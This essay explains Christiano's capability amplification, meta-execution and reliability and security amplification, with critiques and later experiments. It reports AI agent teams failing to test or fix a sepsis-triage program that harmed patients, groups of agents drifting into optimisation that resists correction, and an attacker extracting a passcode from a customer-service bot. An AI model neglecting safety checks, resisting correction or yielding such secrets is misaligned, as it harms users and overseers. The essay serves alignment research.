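# Paul Christiano's capability amplification and why meta-execution was set aside

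## What capability amplification is and what it was for

Capability amplification is a problem in AI alignment, the field of making AI systems do what the people running them intend. The task is to take a weak but well-behaved AI and run many copies of it, with plenty of time and tools, to get behaviour that is stronger and still good. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, posed the problem in October 2016 as part of a plan for training very powerful systems safely. He soon added two related problems, one about agents that fail at random and one about inputs that make agents fail. He also proposed a procedure called meta-execution, in which copies of an agent reach a decision by answering many small questions. By early 2019 he had noted that meta-execution could not work on its own.

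Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016, republished 2019) first appeared on 2 October 2016, and his posts on reliability amplification and security amplification followed on 20 and 26 October. The meta-execution post probably dates from late October or November 2016, because Christiano listed it in *Recent AI control posts*, a roundup of his past month's writing that he shared on the forum LessWrong (2016) on 29 November. He republished the posts in *Iterated Amplification* (2018), a sequence that began on the Alignment Forum on 29 October 2018. The index page of LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification* gives 20 January, 31 January and 6 February 2019 for the three amplification posts. It gives 1 November 2018 for meta-execution, but that post comes last in the sequence and Christiano had announced it for 8 February 2019, so the earlier date may be that of a draft.

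In 2016 capability amplification was part of ALBA, Christiano's proposal for training an aligned reinforcement learner (a system that learns from rewards). He wrote code for ALBA, with stand-ins for the powerful AI, to make himself be precise about how the parts fit together. Capability amplification is one function in that code. In the notes to *alba*, he called the system theoretical and warned of "deal-breaking problems" that would leave a powerful AI misaligned.

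### A step in place of a goal

Training a very capable AI requires some way to specify what it should do, and the obvious options fall short. An AI that copies people will not outperform them. An AI that takes actions that look good to people inherits their errors of judgment, even though it was built partly to improve on that judgment. Simple goals such as keeping a bridge standing leave out nearly everything else we care about, and Christiano thought that writing down our real goals precisely would be a massive project. Many of those goals also concern consequences years or decades away, which are little use as a training signal today. He considered inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers goals from behaviour, the most plausible alternative. But he thought it left hard philosophical problems unsolved and would probably need something like capability amplification anyway.

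A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Christiano avoided having to define a good policy by asking instead for a transformation that turns any policy A into a better one, A⁺. If such a transformation exists and we trust it, we can apply it repeatedly without ever specifying the policy it leads to.

His example is a question-answering system that cannot say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. Asked directly, it answers that it doesn't know. A person with twenty seconds and access to the system can do better:

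- Asked how to quantify solubility, A replies that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.
- Asked how much salt dissolves in a litre, A replies 360 grams.
- Asked how much sugar does, A replies 2 kilograms.

The person divides one number by the other and reports that sugar is about six times more soluble, and this report is the output of A⁺. A supplied the facts, while the person chose the questions and did the division, so some of the added intelligence came from outside A. Christiano's rules permit this, and it matters later because the person's limits are built into everything that follows.

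The general version allows far more than twenty seconds. A takes one second to run through an episode, while the process that implements A⁺ may take a day, a figure Christiano chose for concreteness. The process may start any number of agents that use A, copy them, and let them talk to each other. People may also think about the problem themselves or use any other tools they have. A⁺ receives an observation, produces an action, receives the next observation, and so on until the time runs out, after which it outputs nothing. A⁺ can be better than A despite being far slower, because "better" doesn't include efficiency. One way for it to be better is to handle longer sequences of observations.

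In Christiano's simplest scheme under these rules, one copy of A reads the observation and writes a hint for a second copy, which then acts. Together they have twice as long to think, and the hint only has to be better than no hint. A more complex scheme lets a leader create helpers and question them, and a further version lets those helpers create their own helpers.

Christiano gave two reasons to think capability amplification is easier than building a good AI outright: we start with a policy only slightly weaker than the one we want, and we are allowed to be extremely slow. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on the republished post, thought the first doesn't help, because if a weak policy alone were enough, one could start from a neural network with random weights and amplify that. Shah thought the advantage came from the extra time and computation, and was fairly optimistic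 that a human thinking for long enough could reach what now counts as superhuman performance. I think this is right given the rules of the problem, except that, as Shah also noted, a human-like starting policy that is already aligned and fairly strong would be a real advantage.

### Repeating the step

A single amplification produces something too slow to use, so Christiano paired amplification with training. His scheme starts with A₀ = ∅, the policy that always outputs nothing. Its amplification, A₀⁺, is a person with a day and some tools. The scheme uses A₀⁺ to define a reward function, which scores a model's behaviour during training, and trains a fast agent A₁ that is better than A₀. It then amplifies A₁, trains A₂ under the supervision of A₁⁺, and repeats. Training a fast model to do what the slow amplified system does is now called distillation, and alternating between amplification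 and distillation is called iterated amplification, or IDA.

The safety argument depends on the overseer, the system whose judgment trains the new model, being stronger than that model. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, the LessWrong user zhukeepa likened each round to two steps forward and one step back. The newly trained agent is stronger than the old A but much weaker than A⁺. Since A⁺ is the overseer, it should be able to see through any scheme the new agent comes up with. Imitation gets the new agent started, but most of the hoped-for safety comes from the overseer inspecting the agent's reasoning and from training against worst cases. zhukeepa made this point to correct a common picture of IDA as pure imitation, in which each model merely copies the amplified version of the last.

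A group of well-behaved agents may still behave badly as a whole. zhukeepa's example is a team working to raise YouTube's revenue. One group proposes more views as a subgoal, and another, not knowing what the subgoal is for, competently pursues it by counting every view three times, though nobody on the team is malicious. How to keep behaviour good as capability rises was an open question in the agenda, and the work on reliability and security was meant to answer part of it.

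Christiano could still describe where the loop leads if every step works. Let H be the behaviour of a human together with all the tools other than A. An amplification procedure is then a simple computation that calls H and A as subroutines. Amplifying the trivial policy ∅ gives ∅⁺, which calls only H. Amplifying again gives ∅⁺⁺, which calls H and ∅⁺, so it also reduces to calls to H. By induction, so does every later level. Under mild assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point Ω, a policy that further amplification leaves unchanged.

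Christiano described Ω as very similar to HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is an idealised tree in which a human answers a question with the help of copies of that same human, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that worked on the same problem, starts with a more practical version and builds up to HCH. In that version, a person answers a question by putting sub-questions to copies, with a cap on the total number of calls. Removing the cap gives HCH.

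Nobody could run such a tree. If each question leads to three more, as in the salt and sugar example, the twentieth level alone needs about 3.5 billion people. Distillation is supposed to avoid this by replacing a whole subtree with one fast model at each round. HCH is useful mainly as an upper bound. If copies of H cannot do a task together, however we arrange them, no amplification procedure built from H will reach a policy that can.

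### Reachability

To measure how far a procedure gets, Christiano fixed a class of policies 𝒜 that we know how to run efficiently, for instance everything a ten-layer neural network can implement. He also fixed an ordering: A ⪰ B means that we are at least as happy with A as with B in any situation we think might arise in practice. A policy C is then reachable from A if either of these holds:

- A⁺ ⪰ C, or
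- some policy B in 𝒜 is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

C is reachable from A if a chain of policies in 𝒜 leads from A to C, with the amplification of each policy at least as good as the next policy. (This is Shah's wording. Christiano wrote that each policy is "no better than" the amplification of the previous one, which is looser, because under this ordering two policies can each be better in different situations.) A⁺ is usually too slow to belong to 𝒜, so each step has to return to a policy that does. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅.

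The definition lets you amplify a policy, switch to a policy worse than the result, and amplify that. Chris Leong pointed out that a worse policy may amplify better than a better one, so the definition is of little use without a way to pick the right worse policy, and finding one looked intractable to him. Another commenter, Hoagy, added that exponentially many policies are no better than A⁺, and that he saw no clear way to identify those worth amplifying. A worse policy could amplify better if, for example, one policy gives polished final answers and another gives slightly poorer ones but shows its working. Someone assembling a large answer out of small ones might get further with the second.

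I think the objection succeeds against reachability as a guide to action, because a proof that C is reachable would show that a path exists, but you would still have to search for it. However, the definition needs to allow a drop to a worse policy. Shah considered a simpler definition, in which you keep amplifying A and check whether the result ever matches C. Under that definition, B can be reachable from A, and C from B, while C is not reachable from A. This can only happen if B, though a worse policy than A, amplifies further. Allowing the drop to B makes C reachable from A, which the theory of obstructions, the negative half of Christiano's programme, requires.

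### Obstructions

An obstruction to a given amplification procedure is a division of the set of policies 𝒜 into two parts, 𝓛 and 𝓗, with a gap that the procedure cannot cross. Whichever policy in 𝓛 we amplify, the result never matches or beats a policy in 𝓗. A numerical measure L of policies is also an obstruction if some threshold score splits 𝒜 in this way.

If any policy is unreachable from ∅, an obstruction exists. In this obstruction, 𝓛 contains ∅ and every policy reachable from it, and 𝓗 contains the rest. If amplifying a policy in 𝓛 ever matched one in 𝓗, the policy in 𝓗 would have been reachable. Leong's worry matters less here, because an obstruction rules out reaching 𝓗 from any policy in 𝓛, including the worse policies that amplify surprisingly well. Christiano wanted research to work toward both a procedure that reaches many policies and an obstruction showing that it can reach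 no more.

Christiano worked out one obstruction in a toy model. Suppose a person's brain encodes a random function f that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn a string's value is to feed the string to that person at one bit per second and get their answer. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, nobody can ask about a string longer than N bits. Let 𝓛 be the set of policies that need f only on strings of at most N bits. The person's contributions during the procedure also need f only on those strings, so amplifying a policy in 𝓛 always gives another policy in 𝓛. If the procedure lasts one day, N is 86,400, and no number of rounds will reveal the value of f on a string of 86,401 bits.

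The argument is sound, but it needs an ordering that ranks a policy higher for knowing f on long strings. Christiano's own assessment depended on how much that knowledge matters. If f is noise, nobody should care about losing it, since other random bits would work as well. If f encodes facts about a person's values that take more than a day to draw out, he thought the loss tolerable, because an agent can understand without a deep knowledge of human values that we want nothing terrible to happen, that we want to stay in control, and that it should not fall behind competitors. It can learn the rest later. The commenter Dmitriy Zelenskiy doubted this, because a fast-thinking agent with a crude idea of "terrible" could do catastrophic harm while we were still formally in charge. Christiano worried most about the case where f encodes how to be effective, such as how to make accurate predictions,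 because a policy without that knowledge could lose out to one that has it.

His other example comes without a proof and is more troubling. Copies of H, a person who has one day and has never learned calculus, must together write a very good textbook on general relativity. The natural approaches need at least one copy to understand the theory, but there may be no sequence of messages that could teach it to H in a day. If there is none, the understanding would have to be spread over a great many copies, each writing sentences that correctly explain a theory none of them understands, which Christiano wrote "sounds like a hard problem."

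He did not show that it is impossible, so the textbook is only a candidate obstruction. He suggested experiments in which A is a human thinking for an hour, and he most wanted people to test a case close to the textbook one, where the concepts are slightly too complicated for any one participant to grasp. Ordinary collaboration gives little guidance there, because teams usually rely on somebody understanding each part. Even in 2016 he rated capability amplification less tractable than his other research problems, but he had a candidate procedure, designed so that no single copy would ever need to see the whole of anything.

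## Meta-execution: reaching a decision through small questions

Meta-execution builds a machine out of many copies of an agent A. The machine should have the same values as A and more ability. Each copy says only what should happen next, rather than making the whole decision.

### The procedure

The copies handle only messages. A message is text that may contain pointers, which are labels such as [red] or [blue] that stand for other messages or for agents. Those messages can contain pointers too, so a tree of short messages can represent an object of any size, such as a book or a list with a million entries.

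The machine starts from one question: what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]? The state holds whatever the machine remembers, and the input is what it has just observed. A fresh copy of A receives the question with both pointers unopened. It has four options, and it keeps choosing among them until it takes the last:

- look at what a pointer stands for
- create a new agent and get a pointer to it
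- send a message to an agent and see the reply
- write its own reply, which ends its work and goes back to whoever asked

Suppose that somewhere in the tree an agent has to find the smallest element in [yellow] according to [grey]. Here [yellow] is a list of three numbers and [grey] is an agent that can compare two of them (Christiano illustrated messages with a similar question). Each look and each message costs one operation from the agent's budget, and an agent that sends a question also hands over part of that budget. If the agent starts with 100 operations, the work could go like this:

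1. The agent looks at [yellow] and finds "the list with first element [green] and remaining elements [purple]". It has 99 operations left.
2. It creates a helper and asks for the smallest element in [purple] according to [grey]. The message costs one operation and the agent hands over 50, which leaves 48.
3. The helper treats its two-element list the same way, with a helper of its own and one comparison. This takes 6 operations in all. It replies with a pointer, [black], and returns the other 44, so the first agent has 92.
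4. The first agent asks [grey] which of [green] and [black] is smaller, and hands over 10 operations. [grey] looks at both numbers, replies "the second" and returns 8. The first agent now has 89.
5. The first agent replies with [black].

Nobody read the whole list, and only [grey] saw any numbers. This method takes 5n − 4 operations for a list of n short numbers, or about five million for a million entries. Christiano suggested allowing the first agent about 10⁹ operations. An agent that runs out has to reply at once, but it can use an error message to ask for more.

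The machine still has to turn the final reply into an action. It first asks what string the agent should output, then what the string's first character is, and then what remains. It finds each character's numerical code by asking whether the number is zero and whether it is even or odd. Every question ends in a yes or a no, and the machine asks again if it gets any other reply. Last, it asks what state the agent should end up in, and it can store the reply unchanged because the state is itself a message.

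### Why nothing changes in place

Christiano assumed that A is software, which the machine can save and copy at any moment. When an agent asks A a question, it gets back an answer and a pointer to A′, a copy that remembers the exchange. The agent also keeps its pointer to the original A, which doesn't remember the exchange, and can send its next question to either. Messages are also never modified, so sorting [purple] produces a new list and leaves [purple] unchanged.

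Programmers call this style functional, and Christiano compared his version to the programming language Lisp. He chose it for alignment reasons. In a program that alters data in place, whether an agent should change something depends on assumptions built into the rest of the program. These differ from program to program, and the starting agent would need to know them all in advance. In the functional version, it only needs to know what counts as an accurate and helpful reply. In Ought's wording, an agent should return whatever is most helpful to the agent that created it. Ought noted that this instruction becomes less clear once a change can affect distant parts of the tree.

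The drawback is that nobody can improve an answer after giving it. Ought sketched an alternative in which every question stays open, later workers can revise earlier answers, and the system marks anything that depended on a revised answer as stale. This would help correct mistakes, but Ought had no settled rule for choosing the next question to work on, and only a best guess about how budgets would work.

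### What the indirection adds

Christiano summarized meta-execution as annotated functional programming, plus strong HCH, plus a level of indirection. Annotated functional programming supplies the nested messages and their pointers. In strong HCH, a person can keep a pointer to a copy, ask it follow-up questions, and mention it to others, for instance by telling one copy to let two more debate something.

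The level of indirection is harder to see. Donovan, in *What does meta execution without indirection look like*, guessed that without it the tree would start with the question you want answered instead of the general question about what an agent should do. Donovan also guessed that the indirection mainly adds security, while the other two ingredients mainly add capability.

Ought's account supports much of this. Suppose a machine M asks a person H questions. Without indirection, H receives "Read this book and tell me why x did y" and reads it. With indirection, M starts a second machine wherever it would have called on H, and asks that machine what action to take in context #1. H works inside the second machine, where the question is a tree of pointers that leads down to words and then to single letters. Christiano's code has the same structure. In its expression Meta(HCH(A, n)), HCH(A, n)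 answers questions within a budget of n, and Meta turns it into an agent by asking it what the agent should do.

Pointers can hide the full question from H, just as they hide a long list. If reading the whole question would make H malfunction, the machine may be able to prevent that by having H handle the question in pieces. Apart from security, pointers also let the machine reuse H's choices. If H makes a choice without opening a pointer, that choice is valid whatever the pointer refers to, so the machine can store it and use it again.

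Ought's taxonomy also shows why pointers matter for capability. In its simplest example of recursion, a person has 15 minutes to multiply 351 by 5,019. The person asks one copy for 300 × 5,019 and another for 50 × 5,019, then asks a third to add those two results and 5,019. This works only if each copy can read its whole question, so it would fail on a list of a million items. With pointers, the system can compute anything a computer can, because each person could carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer. This is limited reassurance, because people who follow a rulebook one symbol at a time contribute none of their own judgment, and someone still has to write the rulebook.

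### Trying it with people and with models

Whether people can solve hard problems in small pieces by actually thinking is an empirical question. Experimenters can't copy a person in mid-thought, so they have to use different workers and let them leave notes.

Ben Goldhaber, with help from Ought's team, ran a relay of this kind between September and November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and the organisers expected one person to need 20 to 90 minutes for each. Each player had ten minutes before passing notes and code to someone new. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for a total of 48 hours, and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a one-line bug that nobody could find in ten minutes. One player recalled making the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job,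 such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. They had not compared the two rigorously, and they thought players might get better at dividing up the work with experience. Each player also had the advantage of being able to read the whole problem, which would not be possible in meta-execution.

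In 2019 Ought moved from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of an expert's work (*What we do and why*, 2019). In the main experiment, by William Saunders and colleagues at Ought (2020), an expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of subclaims and short quotes, and another expert added quotes against it. Each judge saw one step of the case, a few hundred characters long, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. A claim passed only if every step did. The analysis covers 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgments.

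Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With the full tree of subclaims and quotes, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected the other 14 true claims. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 65% for a version with quotes but no subclaims, a difference too small to show that the subclaims helped. These figures are also optimistic, because Ought picked the cut-offs after seeing the data. With the cut-offs Ought used to study errors, accuracy fell to 59%, and only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

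One of the mistakes shows how splitting the task can lose evidence that is spread across a text. The false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotes in its favour called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. Anyone who read the review could work this out, but no short quote was enough to show it.

Ought had finished these experiments by the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters, according to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*. Results from trees two levels deep are weak evidence about what a very deep tree could do, and the experiments didn't test the indirection. Still, the activists example is a bad sign for a procedure in which perhaps nobody gets to read a paragraph.

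Language models have since done better with a similar arrangement. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored a long input as a variable in a programming environment instead of showing the model all of it. The model is given the input's length, a short opening passage and instructions for reaching the rest. It then writes code that cuts the input into parts, calls a model on each part and stores the results. Their "symbolic handle" on the input works like a pointer, although they do not mention Christiano's work among their predecessors.

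They tested GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls. One task required comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone, 43.9 with the variable but no sub-calls, 58.0 with one level of sub-calls, and 76.0 with three. On questions about a thousand documents, too many for GPT-5 to take in at once, it scored 88.0 with the variable alone, and one level of sub-calls raised this only to 91.3. Sub-calls helped most where the answer depended on nearly everything in the input.

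More levels of recursion did not always help. On a task of labelling and counting items in a long list, the coding model Qwen3-Coder scored 48.0 with one level and 26.0 with two. It made frequent syntax errors, and deeper recursion spread them to the sub-calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with other models, also found that deeper recursion could cause redundant sub-calls and large costs.

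These systems show that handles and self-calls can add capability. They are closer to HCH with pointers than to full meta-execution, because the top-level model can read any amount of the question and the program can overwrite its variables. The tests measured only performance, so they do not show whether such a machine keeps the values of its parts.

### Do good parts make a good whole?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked this assumption in a March 2018 critique. Suppose we train good people to operate the parts of a Turing machine, and none of them sees the whole. Their goodness doesn't make the machine's behavior good. Allowing them to write a different symbol when they see fit doesn't help, because they can't tell which symbol would be better. The same construction lets Ought's system compute anything, so showing that the system is powerful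 enough doesn't support the claim that it is safe.

Yudkowsky also gave an example in which each agent lives for one day, starts out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. Together, the agents have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He could not see how they would do it except by running a program that none of them understood, and then none of them could judge whether the program was serving good or evil. Christiano had worried, in his similar example of a textbook on general relativity, that the copies might fail to write the book, whereas Yudkowsky worried that the agents might succeed and have no control over the result.

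Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. He planned to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimisation, and that "then we're back to square one." He thought the real disagreement was about how far cognitive work can be broken down, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where his intuitions and Yudkowsky's differed.

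Christiano's reply answers the Turing machine objection to his reasoning, because he wasn't relying on the inference that the example refutes. But he still needs a way to tell problematic optimisation from the harmless kind, and agents who each see only a few messages would struggle to do that.

Christiano described two ways a group could go wrong even if every member is corrigible, meaning honest, helpful to the user and willing to accept correction. In the first, ideas and habits spread through the group, which in effect selects the ones that spread best. These could become powerful goal-seekers in their own right. He thought that making the group more reliable and harder to attack would probably prevent this.

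The other can happen in two steps that each seem harmless. An agent asks what the user wants and gets back a description of the user's values, then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. The group is now optimising for a fixed description and may no longer be open to correction, though nobody intended this. Christiano wrote that good sense is not enough to prevent it, because the people involved have to know which kinds of optimisation cause it. He was counting on theoretical progress that nobody had yet made.

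Ought proposed a partial remedy called reflection. An agent could ask for a pointer to the entire computation so far and have helpers examine it, for instance to check whether any part had searched through more than a million possibilities. But the helpers would also see only small pieces, and Ought suspected that understanding a large computation this way would be hard for the same reasons that any complex problem is hard to solve in pieces.

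More recent evidence suggests that a team can go wrong in a simpler way. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single AI agents and to teams of nine, with one manager and eight coders, and repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one job, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a balance between them.

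With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the two weakest. Greater capability doesn't always widen the gap, though. In building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

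Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to attempt a fix when they did discover it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, though the link was much weaker for the recommender. Reviewing each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification together with one coder who was responsible for the whole program's safety and had authority to change any part of it.

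These were ordinary cooperative agents who kept to their own modules, even though they could have inspected the rest. Their case differs from Yudkowsky's scenario because none of them was running an optimisation it couldn't understand. Meta-execution would let each agent see much less, and it has no equivalent of the safety lead. The agent at the root of the tree could ask whether the whole plan is safe, but the answer would come from copies that had each seen only a few messages.

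## Reliability amplification and security amplification

Even a sound way of combining well-behaved agents has to cope with agents that behave well only most of the time. Christiano distinguished two kinds of failure. An agent may fail at random, as a person might feel a destructive urge on one day in a million. It may also fail because of a particular input, which he called an attack, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Extra copies of the agent help against random failure because the good copies can outvote the bad one, but they don't help against an attack because an argument that persuades one copy will persuade them all.

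Reliability amplification means making random failures rarer. Security amplification means making attacks harder to find.

### How errors multiply

Capability amplification makes random failure more likely. Suppose an amplified agent combines ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad decision ruins the result. The chance of a bad result is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If the next round combines ten such results, the chance rises to 63%, and a third round makes failure almost certain.

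Christiano modelled an unreliable agent as a random draw that gives an aligned agent, which behaves well on every input, with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. Reliability amplification is the task of building an agent of similar ability whose chance of failure is much smaller than ε. As in capability amplification, the new agent may take a day to do what the old one did in a second.

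His scheme for a single decision has three steps:

1. Draw three agents and let them talk for a while.
2. Have each agent propose an action.
3. Let each agent approve any number of the three proposals, and take the one with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

With ε at 1%, all three agents are aligned 97.03% of the time, and the action is then good. Two or more are adversaries 0.03% of the time, and Christiano treated those cases as failures. In the remaining 2.94% of cases, exactly one agent is an adversary, and the result depends on whether the two aligned agents can recognise a good proposal.

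If they can always tell good proposals from bad ones, the scheme fails only when there are at least two adversaries. The chance of that is about 3ε², so the error falls from 1% to 0.03%. If they can't tell at all, their choice is no better than random, and the error stays at about 1%. If they pick the adversary's proposal one time in ten, the error is about 0.3%. Christiano needed only some advantage over chance, because the group could repeat the procedure. He added the vote to his ALBA code and moved the problem from a list headed "will fail" to one headed "needs improvement".

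### What makes this harder than majority voting

Engineers have long made computers reliable by running a calculation three times and taking the majority answer. That works because a calculation has one right answer, whereas a decision may have many. Suppose each agent picks at random from 99 good actions and one bad one. If the agents with good answers can't agree with one another, the bad action is as likely to win the vote as any other, so the error rate stays at 1% however many agents vote.

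Plans with several steps add another difficulty. Three aligned agents may each propose a sensible first step of a different plan. The vote picks one of these steps, and only the agent that proposed it knows how to continue. If that agent later fails, the other two can't take over. So the agents would have to work out a shared plan in notes that any of them could use.

The scheme also needs agents of roughly equal ability. If two people debate a malicious superintelligence, they may manage to reject its proposal, but it can still sway the vote between their own two proposals towards the one with a flaw too subtle for them to see.

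Finally, the model assumes that failure doesn't depend on the question. A commenter on the republished post pointed out that voting can make failure more likely when this assumption is false. If an agent fails on a particular question 60% of the time, a majority of three such agents fails about 65% of the time.

### Making progress on both fronts

Voting costs capability, because agents that spend time arguing have less time to think. Christiano therefore had to show that gains in capability could outrun the cost of keeping the system reliable. Suppose one round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies the error rate by R′. One round of reliability amplification subtracts Δ from capability and divides the error rate by R. Undoing the errors from one capability round then takes log R′ / log R reliability rounds, each of which costs Δ. The system comes out ahead if

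Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a capability round raises capability by 5 points and multiplies the error rate by 8, while a reliability round lowers capability by 1 point and halves the error rate. After one capability round, three reliability rounds would return the error rate to its starting level and leave a net gain of 2 points. A fourth would halve the error rate again and leave a gain of 1. But if each reliability round lowered capability by 2 points, three would lower it by 6, and no mixture of rounds could improve capability without making the system less reliable.

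In the best case, the condition is easy to meet. A vote that fails with probability 3ε² divides an error rate of 1% by about 33 and an error rate of 0.1% by about 333, so R becomes as large as needed once ε is small enough. But Christiano expected agents to agree imperfectly, in which case each vote would reduce the error only by some constant factor. He called the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing." If it failed, he thought, cascading errors could be fatal to the idea of building a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

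The problem is most serious when models learn by imitation, because they copy the overseer's failures. In pure reinforcement learning, an overseer that errs 1% of the time shifts an action's reward by only 0.01, so the model should still avoid very bad actions.

### Voting with language models

Voting can work very well when each step has one right answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without making an error. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a separate set of calls to the model handled each one. For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these tended to come from faulty reasoning.

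By their formula, a small lead in votes can make a perfect solution very likely. Suppose the model errs on 1% of moves, errors are independent, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Requiring the winning move to lead by three votes cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in a million, which gives a 34% chance of completing the puzzle perfectly. Requiring a lead of four raises the chance of a perfect solution to 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

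The prompt supplied the strategy, however, and only exact matches counted as votes for the same answer. The agents therefore never had to agree on a plan or choose among several good answers. The errors also weren't fully independent. A few moves had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) tests a method closer to Christiano's approval vote. One model generates a response, and several checkers independently approve or reject it. If too few approve, the model generates another response.

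In one experiment, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem, and GPT-4o mini got the problem wrong in 62 of 100 trials. With six checkers, 15.6% of accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of a single response. In the other experiment, an attacker tried to extract a secret passcode from a customer service bot and succeeded in 11 of 50 trials (22%). Checking cut this to 3.2%. Each experiment used one prompt, so the results show that the method can work but are only weak evidence of how well it works in general.

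Watts and Sokol also prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as the amount of checking increases. Their proof requires that, of all the responses the generator might produce, the one checkers approve most often is safe. It allows for many good answers, because checkers only have to recognise a good answer, not agree on the best one. But if checkers approve some bad response more often than any good one, a strict enough vote will select it. Watts and Sokol concede that nobody can fully rule this out when the number of possible responses is enormous.

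In the maths experiment, the checkers saw the problem and the final answer but not the user's message insisting on a wrong answer, so the message that had misled the generator could not mislead them directly. This protection probably helped, and voting alone would not have provided it.

### Cutting an attack into pieces

Security amplification aims to give every agent that kind of protection. Christiano measured an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly. He wanted each round to multiply that difficulty, because adding a fixed amount each time would take too many rounds.

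The weaknesses Christiano had in mind originate in people. A powerful search for whatever a person will approve is likely to find tricks, threats and interface bugs that win approval. A model that learns to imitate the person inherits these weaknesses. Security amplification could remove them, but not any new ones that training introduces.

Christiano's candidate procedure was meta-execution, in which agents use pointers to work on an input without reading it whole. An attacker controls the input but not how the agents represent it to each other, so the attacker would have to find an input that still does harm after the agents have broken it into parts.

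His simplest example is an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". The agent doesn't know this, so it can't filter the phrase out. In meta-execution, an agent would receive only "the string with list of characters [x]". Helpers would group the characters into words, and a separate copy would look at each word and answer questions about it. Other copies would assemble the meaning as a claim that [x] has property [y], where [y] stands for "does not satisfy [z]" and [z] for "is currently performing action [w]". The group could understand the sentence without any copy reading the whole sentence.

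The phrase might also turn up in messages the agents write themselves. Christiano suggested that they vary their wording at random, so that an attacker couldn't force them to use any particular unusual phrase. If the phrase still appeared occasionally by chance, reliability amplification could deal with that as a random failure. The scheme would fail if the phrase were a common one, such as "one more", but he thought an agent with that weakness was too insecure to start from. The agents also wouldn't have to split everything into words at once. One round could break a long message into sentences, and a later round could break the sentences into words.

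Splitting up the words of an argument won't protect against one that is more persuasive than it should be, because somebody still has to judge whether the conclusion follows. Christiano hoped the agents could judge this more abstractly, by asking whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] and then examining the record of how they were persuaded. If a step was misleading, they could examine it in the same way. But there might be an argument that convinces the agents, and the record of how it convinced them might convince them too, and so on at every level. Such an argument would be an obstruction, because the difficulty of finding it would limit how secure the system could become, however many rounds were run.

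Christiano wasn't sure that this would count as a weakness. He found it hard to construct a plainly wrong argument that passed every review, and he took passing them all as a sign that the agents were convinced for reasons they endorsed. But reviews that use the agents' own standards wouldn't catch a mistake in those standards. For example, an agent that trusts confident experts too much would see nothing wrong with a record of itself believing one.

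Some judgments may not break down into smaller parts. For example, a person may react immediately to a thought experiment and be unable to explain the reaction. In such cases, Christiano suggested asking about many variations and treating each reaction as one piece of evidence. This helps if the problem is the wording, but not if the intuition itself is wrong.

### How simple must a question be?

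In 2018 Christiano gave a more formal version of the argument. Imagine asking him to choose a question at random, using any of the harmless methods he might think of. Let µ(Q) be the probability that he ends up with question Q. The complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, a question that he would choose one time in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits.

The agents keep breaking questions down until they reach ones too simple to break down further. Christiano hoped that the simplest attack on one agent would be more complex than any of these basic questions. The group could then split any question complex enough to contain an attack into pieces too simple to contain one. An attack on the group would have to be more complex than an attack on one agent, and building groups out of groups would increase the required complexity again.

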